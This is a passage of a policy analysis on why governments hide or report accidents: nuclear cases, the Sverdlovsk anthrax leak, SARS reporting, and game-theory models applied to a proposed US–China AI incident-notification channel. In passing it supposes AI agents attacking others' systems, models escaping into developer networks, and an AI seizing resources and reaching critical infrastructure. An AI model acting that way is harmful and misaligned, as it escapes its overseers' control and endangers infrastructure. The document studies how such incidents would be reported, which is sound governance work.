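The IAEA asked 43 countries whether they knew of an event that could have caused the cloud, and none reported one. Russia cited a statement by Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that oversees Mayak, that no incidents had occurred at its sites. No country has accepted responsibility, as far as the public record shows.

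Outsiders detected the 2017 accident and traced it to a probable source in Russia, but Russia did not report it. Denial may have had few consequences for Russia. The concentrations in Europe were too low to endanger the public, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). Foreign governments therefore had no urgent need for Russian information and little reason to press for it. Russia could also argue that, at such low concentrations, the release had no safety significance for another state and the convention did not require a notice.

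### Nyonoksa and the missing data

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. Two days later the corporation said that the accident had involved "isotopic power sources" but gave few other details. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb 2019) reports that researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images and ship-tracking data to conclude that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A Rosatom ship that specialises in nuclear cargo had been nearby. A Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm their conclusion on 21 August.

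Russia hosts and operates seven of the stations that sample the air for the nuclear test-ban organisation, the CTBTO. Some of them stopped sending data two days after the explosion, and by 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, added that sending the data was voluntary and that the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development.

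Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, relays a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. The stations could still have shared a network fault. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that one of them, Bilibino in the far east of Siberia, was outside the CTBTO's simulated map of the plume. Switching it off would therefore have hidden little. But a shared fault just after a nuclear accident would also be quite a coincidence, and deliberate interference seems more likely.

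If the aim was to hide the use of a reactor, Russia's own weather service soon undermined it by publishing a list of isotopes, found in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, that only nuclear fission would have produced. Two of the silent stations were working again by 20 August.

When the IAEA contacted Russia, Russia's emergencies ministry replied that the convention did not apply, partly because the facility was not for peaceful uses. That reason is hard to reconcile with the text if the missile had a reactor, because the convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". The ministry also said that radiation in the region was at its natural level. This is a stronger argument, because the duty to notify depends on a significant release across a border.

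In practice, data from a monitoring station are independent only if the state being monitored can't switch the station off. The filters that detected fallout from Chernobyl were in Sweden, under Swedish control.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and the known animal cases were all within about 50 kilometres, so foreign sensors had nothing to record.

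Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. That March the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet foreign ministry what had happened. A few days later the ministry falsely replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Article 5 of the 1971 agreement allows this kind of inquiry for nuclear incidents.

The Soviet explanation was also believable, because anthrax was native to the region and sheep had died of it. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 human cases, 79 of which they said had started in the gut. Several American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. American intelligence agencies had correctly blamed a leak of spores from a military laboratory in the city, but they couldn't prove it.

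Proof came after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 the Russian press quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Meselson's team arrived the following month. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of 68 people who had died, interviews with families, gravestones, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

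The team mapped where 66 victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. Between the first class and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, so the spores must have escaped that day.

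The wind readings came from Sverdlovsk's airport through an archive in Colorado. They were of little use until someone knew where the victims had been, and only people in the city could provide that information.

### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The laboratory was a sensitive subject because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing or producing such weapons. The convention has no verification system. In 1986 its members agreed instead to send each other yearly declarations on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

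The convention had 189 members in December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Roughly a hundred members, a little over half, have filed a declaration each year recently, but for most of the system's history fewer than half did. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also point to doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and note that they receive little analysis. Outsiders can't read many of them, because the United Nations publishes a declaration only if the state that filed it agrees.

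Declarations can also be false. The Soviet Union began filing them in 1987, while it was running an enormous secret weapons programme. Other governments had no right to inspect the laboratories it declared or the ones it left out.

Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A working group now has a mandate that includes compliance and verification, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the convention's members could not agree on a programme of work, according to their *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group is due to meet again on 7 December 2026.

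### SARS and the International Health Regulations

An outbreak of a contagious disease is harder to keep inside a country. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), then a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003. The ministry later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, 87 days earlier (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*).

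By February many people in Guangdong province were sending phone and internet messages about SARS. Reports also circulated on ProMED-mail, an email service that health workers use to share news of outbreaks. The Transparency Policy Project credits these unofficial reports with prompting the WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. Later that month an infected doctor travelled to Hong Kong. SARS eventually reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people.

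Figures published after the acknowledgement were still unreliable. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing had far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the official count for the city rose from 37 to 339.

Under the international rules of the time, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no formal duty to report SARS. The WHO's members replaced those rules in 2005 with new International Health Regulations, which took effect on 15 June 2007. Under Article 6, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. It must notify if the event meets at least two of four criteria: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk that other countries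 will restrict travel or trade. It must always report a case of SARS, smallpox, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

Article 9 of the regulations also lets the WHO act on unofficial sources such as press reports and ProMED-mail, though it must first consult the government concerned and try to verify the information. The same article requires states to tell the WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a risk in another country that could spread. Like Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, this places the duty to report on the state that detects the problem.

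Article 10 requires a government to give at least an initial reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks it to verify a report. If the government then refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. Verification here means asking the government to confirm or deny the report. The WHO has no power to send inspectors to a country that doesn't want them.

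Covid-19 tested these articles. A message about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan appeared on ProMED-mail on 30 December 2019. The WHO asked China about the cases on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. The delay of two or three days was still much shorter than 87 days, probably partly because of the unofficial message.

### Studies of why governments report late

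Disease outbreaks, unlike nuclear accidents, are common enough to study statistically. Researchers have mainly asked whether governments report late because they can't identify an outbreak in time or because they don't want to disclose it. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop tested both explanations in *Concealing Disease* (2019), using a dataset of how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found evidence that both inability and unwillingness delay reports. Better laboratories may therefore not be enough to speed up reporting if a government expects other countries to block its trade and travel as soon as it reports an outbreak.

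McAlarnen and colleagues measured the number of days between the first record of an outbreak and the first public report of it, for 318 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. They assumed that an outbreak has the same chance *p* of becoming public on each day, so that the probability of a delay of exactly *y* days is

Pr(*Y* = *y*) = *p*(1 − *p*)^*y*

and the average delay is (1 − *p*)/*p* days. They then let *p* vary with press freedom, internet use, health spending, mobile phone subscriptions and whether the disease comes from animals, and compared 32 versions of the model.

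Press freedom and internet use had the strongest links with shorter reporting delays. The expected delay was more than a month in a country without internet users, and one day where 75 people in 100 were online. China's expected delay fell from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 days in 2009, which means the daily chance of a report rose from about 7 to 15 per cent. At the 2003 rate, about one outbreak in nine would still be unreported after 30 days, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at the 2009 rate.

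These are the model's predictions from China's characteristics, not measurements of how Chinese officials behaved. The study also counted the first public report from any source. According to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, WHO reports made up only 33 per cent of first public communications about outbreaks. A short delay may therefore mean that a government was honest, or only that its citizens reported the outbreak first.

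*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) comes closer to isolating the government's choice of whether to report. It uses reports of meningitis that 54 African countries made to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. In 1988, after an outbreak associated with the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims took effect, which gave countries more reason not to report the disease. From 1996, a new scheme provided vaccines, so reporting could also bring help.

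Fewer countries reported meningitis after 1988, and the drop was greatest among those that had previously reported relatively few cases. After 1996, more of the countries that had previously reported no outbreaks began reporting them. The method compares each country with itself over time, so fixed differences such as geography or a long-standing form of government can't explain the result. Changes in the disease might explain part of it. Vaccinating pilgrims could have prevented some outbreaks, and in 1996 Africa had its worst meningitis epidemic on record, which would have been difficult for any government to hide.

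### What the cases support

| Case | What outsiders could detect | The government's first account | Time until it acknowledged the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Rumours and press reports | Contaminated meat | 13 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radioactivity, traced to Soviet reactors within hours | Denial, then four sentences | Almost 3 days |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Messages and emails, later the virus itself | 300 cases and five deaths | 87 days |
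| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Radioactivity across Europe, traced to the southern Urals | Denial | Never |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Satellite images, ship movements and some radiation data | An accident with "isotopic power sources" | 2 days for the nuclear element, 13 for the apparent type of missile |

Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk are the most useful pair to compare, because the same state was responsible for both and the accidents were only seven years apart. Detectability was probably one reason for the difference between three days and 13 years, but there were others. The Soviet Union had a more open leader in 1986 than in 1979, and it couldn't evacuate a whole city without many people noticing. It also had more to hide in Sverdlovsk, where the truth would have exposed a treaty violation.

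All five accidents happened in the Soviet Union, Russia or China, so the table can't separate the effects of detection from those of authoritarian government. Democracies also withhold information about accidents. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the British government admitted the accident but kept the full inquiry report secret until 1988. A free press makes the two causes harder to separate, because it lets outsiders find out about an accident and also gives the government more reason to be honest.

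Detection does not fully explain whether states admit accidents, since good evidence in the ruthenium case led to no admission. A government seems more likely to disclose an accident when others can detect it and also need to know about it. The prospect of trade losses discourages states from reporting outbreaks, and detection weakens this deterrent only if the losses would follow even without a report.

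A government that detects a rival's accident may also keep quiet about it. A tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in 1957, and the Central Intelligence Agency had reports of a disaster there within a few years. The Western public heard about it from an exiled Soviet scientist in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it only in 1989.

As with AI incidents, no dataset includes the accidents that states have hidden perfectly. Sverdlovsk is in this table because the Soviet Union collapsed while witnesses were still alive. If other undetectable accidents have stayed secret, the typical delay for such cases is longer than 13 years, and detection matters more than the table suggests. The table may also be biased in the other direction, because a government that promptly reports a small accident nobody else could have seen attracts little attention, and historians rarely write about it.

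## Whether a duty to notify has value when concealment cannot be detected

The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident, which Swedish instruments had detected, within three days. The truth about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, which no foreign instrument had recorded, took 13 years to emerge. A sceptic could argue from such cases that a duty to notify other countries of AI incidents would be worthless, since most AI incidents are closer to Sverdlovsk. The argument has three premises:

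1. A government reports an embarrassing incident only if others would probably discover its silence.
2. Other governments would probably not discover silence about an AI incident.
3. A government learns nothing from a rival's report, or from a rival's silence, if it can't check either.

Each of the three premises is true of only some incidents. If all three were true of every incident, a duty to notify would produce almost no reports of embarrassing incidents, and any that did arrive would be useless.

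### When a government gains by reporting

Suppose a government learns of an incident at one of its AI companies. Reporting it does the government some harm *c*, which includes embarrassment and any secrets the report gives away. Reporting also has a benefit *b*, such as help from the other side or a lower risk that the other side mistakes the incident for an attack. If the government stays silent, the other side finds out with probability *p*, and the government then suffers harm *k* from lost trust or retaliation.

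Reporting is therefore worth *b* − *c*, and silence costs *pk* on average. The government does better by reporting if *b* − *c* ≥ −*pk*, or

*b* + *pk* ≥ *c*

With invented values of *c* = 10, *b* = 4 and *k* = 30, the government gains by reporting only if *p* is above (10 − 4)/30, or 0.2. If the benefit *b* is 12 instead of 4, it gains by reporting even when *p* is zero.

So the first premise is false when a government wants something it can get only by reporting. If criminals stole a dangerous model and could use it against either country, the government that lost it might want the other's help more than it feared the embarrassment. The sceptic could fairly answer that a government would report such a theft without any treaty. In the harder cases, *b* is smaller than *c*, and the premise is right that some chance of exposure is necessary.

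*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a similar problem in domestic law, where people or firms can admit a harmful act, such as a chemical spill, to an authority. Those who admit it pay a fixed penalty. The authority inspects some of those who stay silent, and any it catches pay a larger penalty. People confess if the fixed penalty is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of an inspection. This is the condition above with *b* set to zero, so without inspections, people confess only if the fixed penalty is zero.

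The authority can also save money by encouraging confessions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms have had a spill and the authority inspects one firm in five. Without self-reporting, it inspects 200 firms. If it sets the fixed penalty for confessing at a fifth of the larger penalty for being caught, the 100 firms confess, and it inspects only 180 of the other 900. The expected penalty is the same, so firms have as much reason as before to avoid spills. Firms that dislike risk would accept a fixed penalty slightly above that level.

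No authority above the United States and China can set penalties or carry out inspections. But each government can make reporting less risky for the other, for example by promising not to publish a notice or use it to justify sanctions. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated policy proposal, takes this approach. Governments would report within 48 hours any AI incident that seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. These thresholds are far lower than the one Karson and Koh suggest for the US–China channel, so the two governments would get plenty of practice at reporting. However, a joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports, and a government might worry about what its rival's developers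 would learn.

### How likely exposure would have to be

In the earlier four-step detection example, which also used invented figures, another country had a 4.5 per cent chance of learning about a serious AI failure. With *p* = 0.045 and *k* = 30, the expected penalty for silence is 1.35. Adding the benefit of 4 gives 5.35, which is less than the cost of 10, so the government stays silent. The table shows what would change its choice.

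| Change | *b* + *pk* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.35 | 10 | Silence |
| Logging and recognition both succeed 90 per cent of the time, so *p* = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.2025 | 10.075 | 10 | Report, narrowly |
| The penalty rises from 30 to 134 | 10.03 | 10 | Report, narrowly |
| The benefit rises from 4 to 9 | 10.35 | 10 | Report |
| The cost falls from 10 to 5 | 5.35 | 5 | Report |

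Raising the penalty looks like the least promising of these changes, because it would have to more than quadruple, and a threat to break off relations over an unreported laboratory escape might not be believable. Halving what a state loses by reporting seems more realistic, if that state can trust the receiving government with the notice.

The second premise may not hold for a government with many incidents to hide, because at least one will probably come to light. If it hides 20 independent incidents, the chance of this is about 60 per cent. But hiding them also avoids the net loss from reporting, which is 6 per incident and 120 in total. The loss from the first exposure would therefore have to exceed about 200 (120 divided by 0.6) for concealment to be the worse policy. It could be that large if one exposed lie would destroy the other side's trust on every subject, including military matters.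 Otherwise the government still does better by repeatedly hiding incidents.

Exposure also has to come soon enough to matter to the people who decide to conceal an incident. The officials who lied about Sverdlovsk in 1980 had little reason to fear that a different government would admit the truth in 1992.

But officials don't know *p*, and the events of 2026 should make them less confident that it is low. OpenAI probably did not expect outsiders to reassemble more than 80,000 pieces of its agents' code from public links. If a government thinks *p* could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely, it should act as if *p* were 0.2. With the original figures, that is just high enough for the government to report.

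The outsiders' successes in 2026 mostly involved careless agents that had attacked other people's computers, and American companies that journalists and independent researchers watch closely. The second premise now looks doubtful for attacks of that kind, but it still seems right for a stolen model that the thief keeps private, or an escape that ends inside the developer's network.

### What the other side can infer from silence

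Suppose there is a probability *q* that a country has a serious AI incident in a given month, and that its government reports a share *r* of such incidents. Its rival sees a month without a report. The chance that the month contained an incident is

*q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *qr*)

The numerator is the chance of an unreported incident, and the denominator is the chance of a month without a report. The table uses *q* = 0.2 and shows the expected outcomes over 100 months.

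| Share reported (*r*) | Months with a report | Silent months | Incidents in the silent months | Chance of an incident in a silent month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |

A government's silence is uninformative only if it never reports anything. If it reports even half of its incidents, its silence gives a rival some reassurance. The share of incidents reported, *r*, also falls when a government doesn't know about its own companies' incidents, even if it is honest.

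However, the rival doesn't know *r* and can't easily measure it when concealment leaves no trace. Suppose it thinks the government is equally likely to report 90 per cent of incidents or none. After one silent month, it should put the chance of a hidden incident at about 12 per cent, still below 20 per cent. But after 12 silent months in a row, it should be about 92 per cent sure that the government never reports, and the chance of a hidden incident in any one of those months rises to about 18.5 per cent. A long silence could also mean that incidents are rarer than the rival thought. If the US–China channel carries no messages for years, each side will learn less and less from the other's silence.

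A single honest report would show that the government does not always conceal incidents. It would be weaker evidence that the government reports serious incidents, since a government could admit small ones to build trust and still hide serious ones.

### Why silence need not be suspicious

A result in economics suggests that honest parties should be able to expose dishonest ones by speaking up. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can reveal or withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

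Suppose a product comes in ten grades and each seller can prove the grade of their product. The seller of the best grade does so. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has one of the other nine, so the seller of the next-best grade also gains by showing proof. This continues until only the seller of the worst grade has nothing to gain, and buyers can treat silence as proof of the worst grade. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom shows that sellers disclose everything if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding.

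AI incidents meet neither condition. Reporting an incident has drawbacks for the government that does it, and a foreign government can't tell whether its rival has withheld anything. A government with a clean record also has nothing like a certificate to show, because it can prove that an incident happened but can hardly prove that none did.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that company managers keep quiet about facts that would change the share price because investors aren't sure the managers know anything. A manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives a formula for the chance that a silent seller has no information. For a government that must report incidents, the equivalent chance, that a silent month had no incident, is (1 − *q*) /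 (1 − *qr*), or one minus the chance of a hidden incident given above. With *q* = 0.2 and half of all incidents reported, about 89 per cent of silent months had no incident, so a government that hides one can pass for a government that had none.

This model fits AI better than Milgrom's does, because governments often won't know what has happened inside their companies. Better domestic reporting would make such ignorance less plausible. If the United States knew that Chinese developers had to report every escape to their regulator, and believed that they did, it would have less reason to accept ignorance as the explanation for Beijing's silence.

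In Dye's later paper, a seller caught withholding bad news has to compensate the buyer. Over a wide range of assumptions, raising the compensation makes sellers disclose less often. This is apparently because buyers expect some money back if a silent seller has deceived them, so they pay more when the seller is silent, which makes silence more attractive. Governments seldom compensate each other for concealment, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But harsh penalties could have a similar effect if they lead a rival to trust silence too much.

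Penalties can also discourage late admissions. A government that has missed its deadline faces the penalty *k* if it confesses, but only a chance of *k* if it doesn't. An agreement could make it possible to still meet the condition *b* + *pk* ≥ *c* by penalizing a late report much less than an exposed lie.

### What a report adds

When one country's AI agent damages another's power grid, the victim can see the damage but not whether it was intended. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that an American agent attacked by accident, and Washington then sends a notice that it was an accident, as it would after any real accident. If Washington would also send this notice after every deliberate attack, the officials have learned nothing, and the sceptic's third premise is right. If it would risk lying after only one in five deliberate attacks, the officials should raise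 their estimate of the chance of an accident to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92 per cent.

Whether a government would risk such a lie depends on how much detail the notice must include. If a notice listed the internet addresses an agent used and the hours it was active, the victim could search its own logs for them. So a report can be easy to check even when the incident would have been very hard to discover. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face took only about a day to match their records once they compared them, and Australia's officials could investigate the Medicare breach once they had read the email about it.

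An embarrassing report is also somewhat credible even when unchecked, because a government has little reason to invent an accident that makes it look careless. But it might invent one to disguise an attack, explain away evidence about to come out, or see how its rival responds.

### Benefits that do not depend on detection

Even if *p* were zero, a duty to notify could have benefits that the sceptic's argument leaves out. The most direct is help against a danger that threatens both countries. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines a third country's AI system gathering resources on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. If China noticed first, the two governments might have only minutes to act together. China would have little to be ashamed of and much to gain, so it would not need the threat of exposure to make it call.

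A notice can also explain an effect before the other side misreads it. In another of Ruhl's examples, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Chinese navy can see the drone but might mistake its behaviour for an attack. ChinaTechNews.com reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave preventing misunderstandings as a purpose of the AI dialogue in November.

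The nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow offer some evidence for this benefit. The two governments agreed in 1987 to set up the centres to exchange notices under arms control agreements. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centres to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe this as a successful use of the channel. Russia could presumably see signs of the alert but not verify the American intention, and it seems to have accepted the message.

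Their contrasting case is from January 1995, when Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the defence ministry. President Boris Yeltsin and his military chiefs spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. The failure was in communication between Russian ministries, since Norway had met its obligation to notify and Russia's sensors had worked.

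That kind of failure is easier to prevent if officials practise. Staff at the centres contact each other every two hours to test the line, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START. The line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have reduced the risk of misunderstanding but concede that there is little public evidence of this. Such evidence would be hard to find because nobody can observe the crises that a routine message prevented.

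The American senators who first proposed the centres wanted them to do much more, including discussing nuclear doctrine and handling crises. The governments agreed on routine notices instead. This suggests that, for AI, regular notices about minor matters might be a better start than a hotline that both sides keep for emergencies.

A right to ask questions would be valuable for similar reasons. The 1971 accidents agreement lets each party request information but doesn't oblige the other to answer. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, calls for regular meetings at which officials would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review past incidents. It is modelled on a US–China military agreement that provides for regular talks about safety at sea. The reviews would give each side a regular occasion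 to ask about something it had noticed, such as an unexplained outage.

A government can lie in its answer, as the Soviet foreign ministry did when the American embassy asked about Sverdlovsk. But an official lie is riskier than silence because the government can no longer plead ignorance, so the penalty *k* is larger if the truth emerges.

### Harms of notices that nobody can check

A duty to notify could leave a country worse off than no duty if its officials trusted a dishonest rival's silence. In the earlier example, an observer who believes the rival reports 90 per cent of its incidents will put the chance of an incident in a silent month at 2.4 per cent. If the rival in fact reports none, the true figure is 20 per cent. The observer might then spend less on its own monitoring.

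False reports are dangerous too. A government could attack through an AI agent and then use the channel to call the attack a malfunction, delaying the victim's response by hours.

The benefits and risks of openness may also differ between the two states. Suppose journalists and researchers have a 25 per cent chance of exposing an undisclosed American incident, but only a 5 per cent chance of exposing a Chinese one. With the original values of *b*, *c* and *k*, Washington would report its incidents and Beijing would not, although both had made the same promise. American officials might come to see the channel as a one-way flow of information about American failures.

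A report can also reveal how a model works, which defences failed and whether anyone has repaired them. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who values talks partly because they could show Washington China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read such remarks, and some probably see the talks as a similar chance to learn about American vulnerabilities. A government that expects its rival to treat a notice as intelligence will estimate a higher *c*.

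This fear is particularly strong for theft. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by harvesting their outputs, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless. If someone stole an American model's weights, Washington would have to decide whether to notify Beijing, which it might suspect of involvement. Washington could wait until it had ruled out Beijing's involvement, but by then the thief would have had time to copy and use the model.

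### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998, and they added a telephone link between their militaries a decade later. Both have a poor record. Calls to the hotline went unanswered after the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001.

In 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues as part of a wider protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China didn't formally suspend the military link, but Karson and Koh judge that the cancellations made it effectively unusable for a time. China again left it unused during the balloon incident of 2023.

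Both governments knew about the bombing, the collision, the visit and the balloon, and the calls still failed. So even a perfect system for detecting AI incidents wouldn't guarantee that anyone in Beijing would answer the phone. An unanswered call might make matters worse, because the caller could take the silence as hostility when the official at the other end might only be waiting for instructions.

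Crisis lines have had at least one apparent success. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military link to assure his counterpart that none was coming. His counterpart could not verify this, just as a state could not verify a notice about an AI incident. Ruhl treats China's habit of ignoring crisis lines as a reason to put more effort into them, but it is also a reason not to rely on one during the first serious AI incident.

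### What commentators expect of the channel

Commentators on the 2026 channel disagree more about its purpose than about whether it can work without verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification and is therefore not arms control. She would judge it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, the sceptic is judging the channel against a purpose it doesn't have.

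Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, makes the most direct case against the sceptic. He argues that the mechanism requires the two countries only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. In his view, named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. His argument about intentions is convincing only if officials use the line before they have made up their minds. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told the same reporters that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust.

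Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a confidence-building measure of this kind would be easy to achieve. He asks whether the two governments will use it effectively, and points out that it doesn't involve private companies. That omission seems serious because the facts of most of the 2026 incidents were in a company's records.

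Karson and Koh, at IAPS, regard a voluntary channel as one of the cheapest ways to manage the risks of AI. They worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Their main safeguard is that both sides should see roughly equal danger in AI incidents, so that neither thinks it is doing the other a favour. In the reporting condition, they rely on *b*, because a voluntary channel creates almost no *k*.

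In *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The failed calls of 1999 and 2001 support their argument, but such a habit can lapse when relations worsen, as the military dialogues did in 2022.

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong model. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they control them through chains of command, but developers around the world use AI models from both countries. Days after the summit, the channel still seemed to be just an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical staff. Even if the line worked, a warning about a flaw in a widely used model would have to reach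 people well beyond those two offices.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns American officials against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits on AI, which could help other countries catch up. R Street would presumably accept a channel for messages but oppose a binding duty to notify backed by inspections. If that view prevails in Washington, it will also restrict what the two sides can do to raise the chance of detecting concealment.

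### Compliance without enforcement

Scholars of international law had a similar dispute in the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaty promises, even without the threat of sanctions. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and after signing, their officials tend to follow the rules instead of recalculating the advantage each time. When states do break a promise, it is often because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or changing policy takes time. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended clearer rules, more openness and practical help.

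George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They suspected that states comply so often because most treaties require little more than the members would have done anyway. They called a treaty *deep* if it required members to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger punishment to deter cheating.

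The reporting condition makes the disagreement easy to see. Moving *b* to the other side gives

*pk* ≥ *c* − *b*

where *c* − *b* is roughly what Downs and his colleagues meant by depth. An incident with a benefit of 12 and a cost of 10 has a depth below zero, and a government will report it without enforcement. An incident with a benefit of 4 has a depth of 6, which the expected penalty has to match. A channel on which governments reported every incident of the first kind would have an excellent record of compliance, and nobody would learn from that record how they had handled the others.

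Chayes and Chayes's account nevertheless explains the easier incidents well. Two governments that both want to exchange warnings may fail to do so because they haven't agreed who should call whom. Norway's 1995 rocket notice also failed, for reasons still unknown but without any sign of bad faith. The account also fits domestic reporting, since a government that lacks the capacity to learn of incidents needs better institutions more than it needs threats. It fits much less well when a government knows its developer has lost control of a secret model and wants to hide it.

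The dispute also bears on whether the US–China channel should be binding. If concealment can never be detected (*p* = 0), the penalty *k* deters no one, whatever its size. A binding duty then has little advantage over the voluntary channel that Karson and Koh propose, except that officials who take legal obligations seriously may follow it routinely. A duty becomes more valuable as *p* rises, because a state that stays silent would be breaking a commitment, which increases the penalty if the concealment is exposed.

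## Network telemetry as a check on reports

*Network telemetry*, the records of traffic between computers, is the closest equivalent for AI incidents to the Swedish air filters that picked up Chernobyl's fallout. An AI agent that breaks into someone else's systems sends data through equipment belonging to several companies, often in more than one country, and any of them may keep a record. With enough of these records, a government would be more likely to notice if a rival failed to report an incident, and could check the details of any report the rival did send.

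### What the records contain and who holds them

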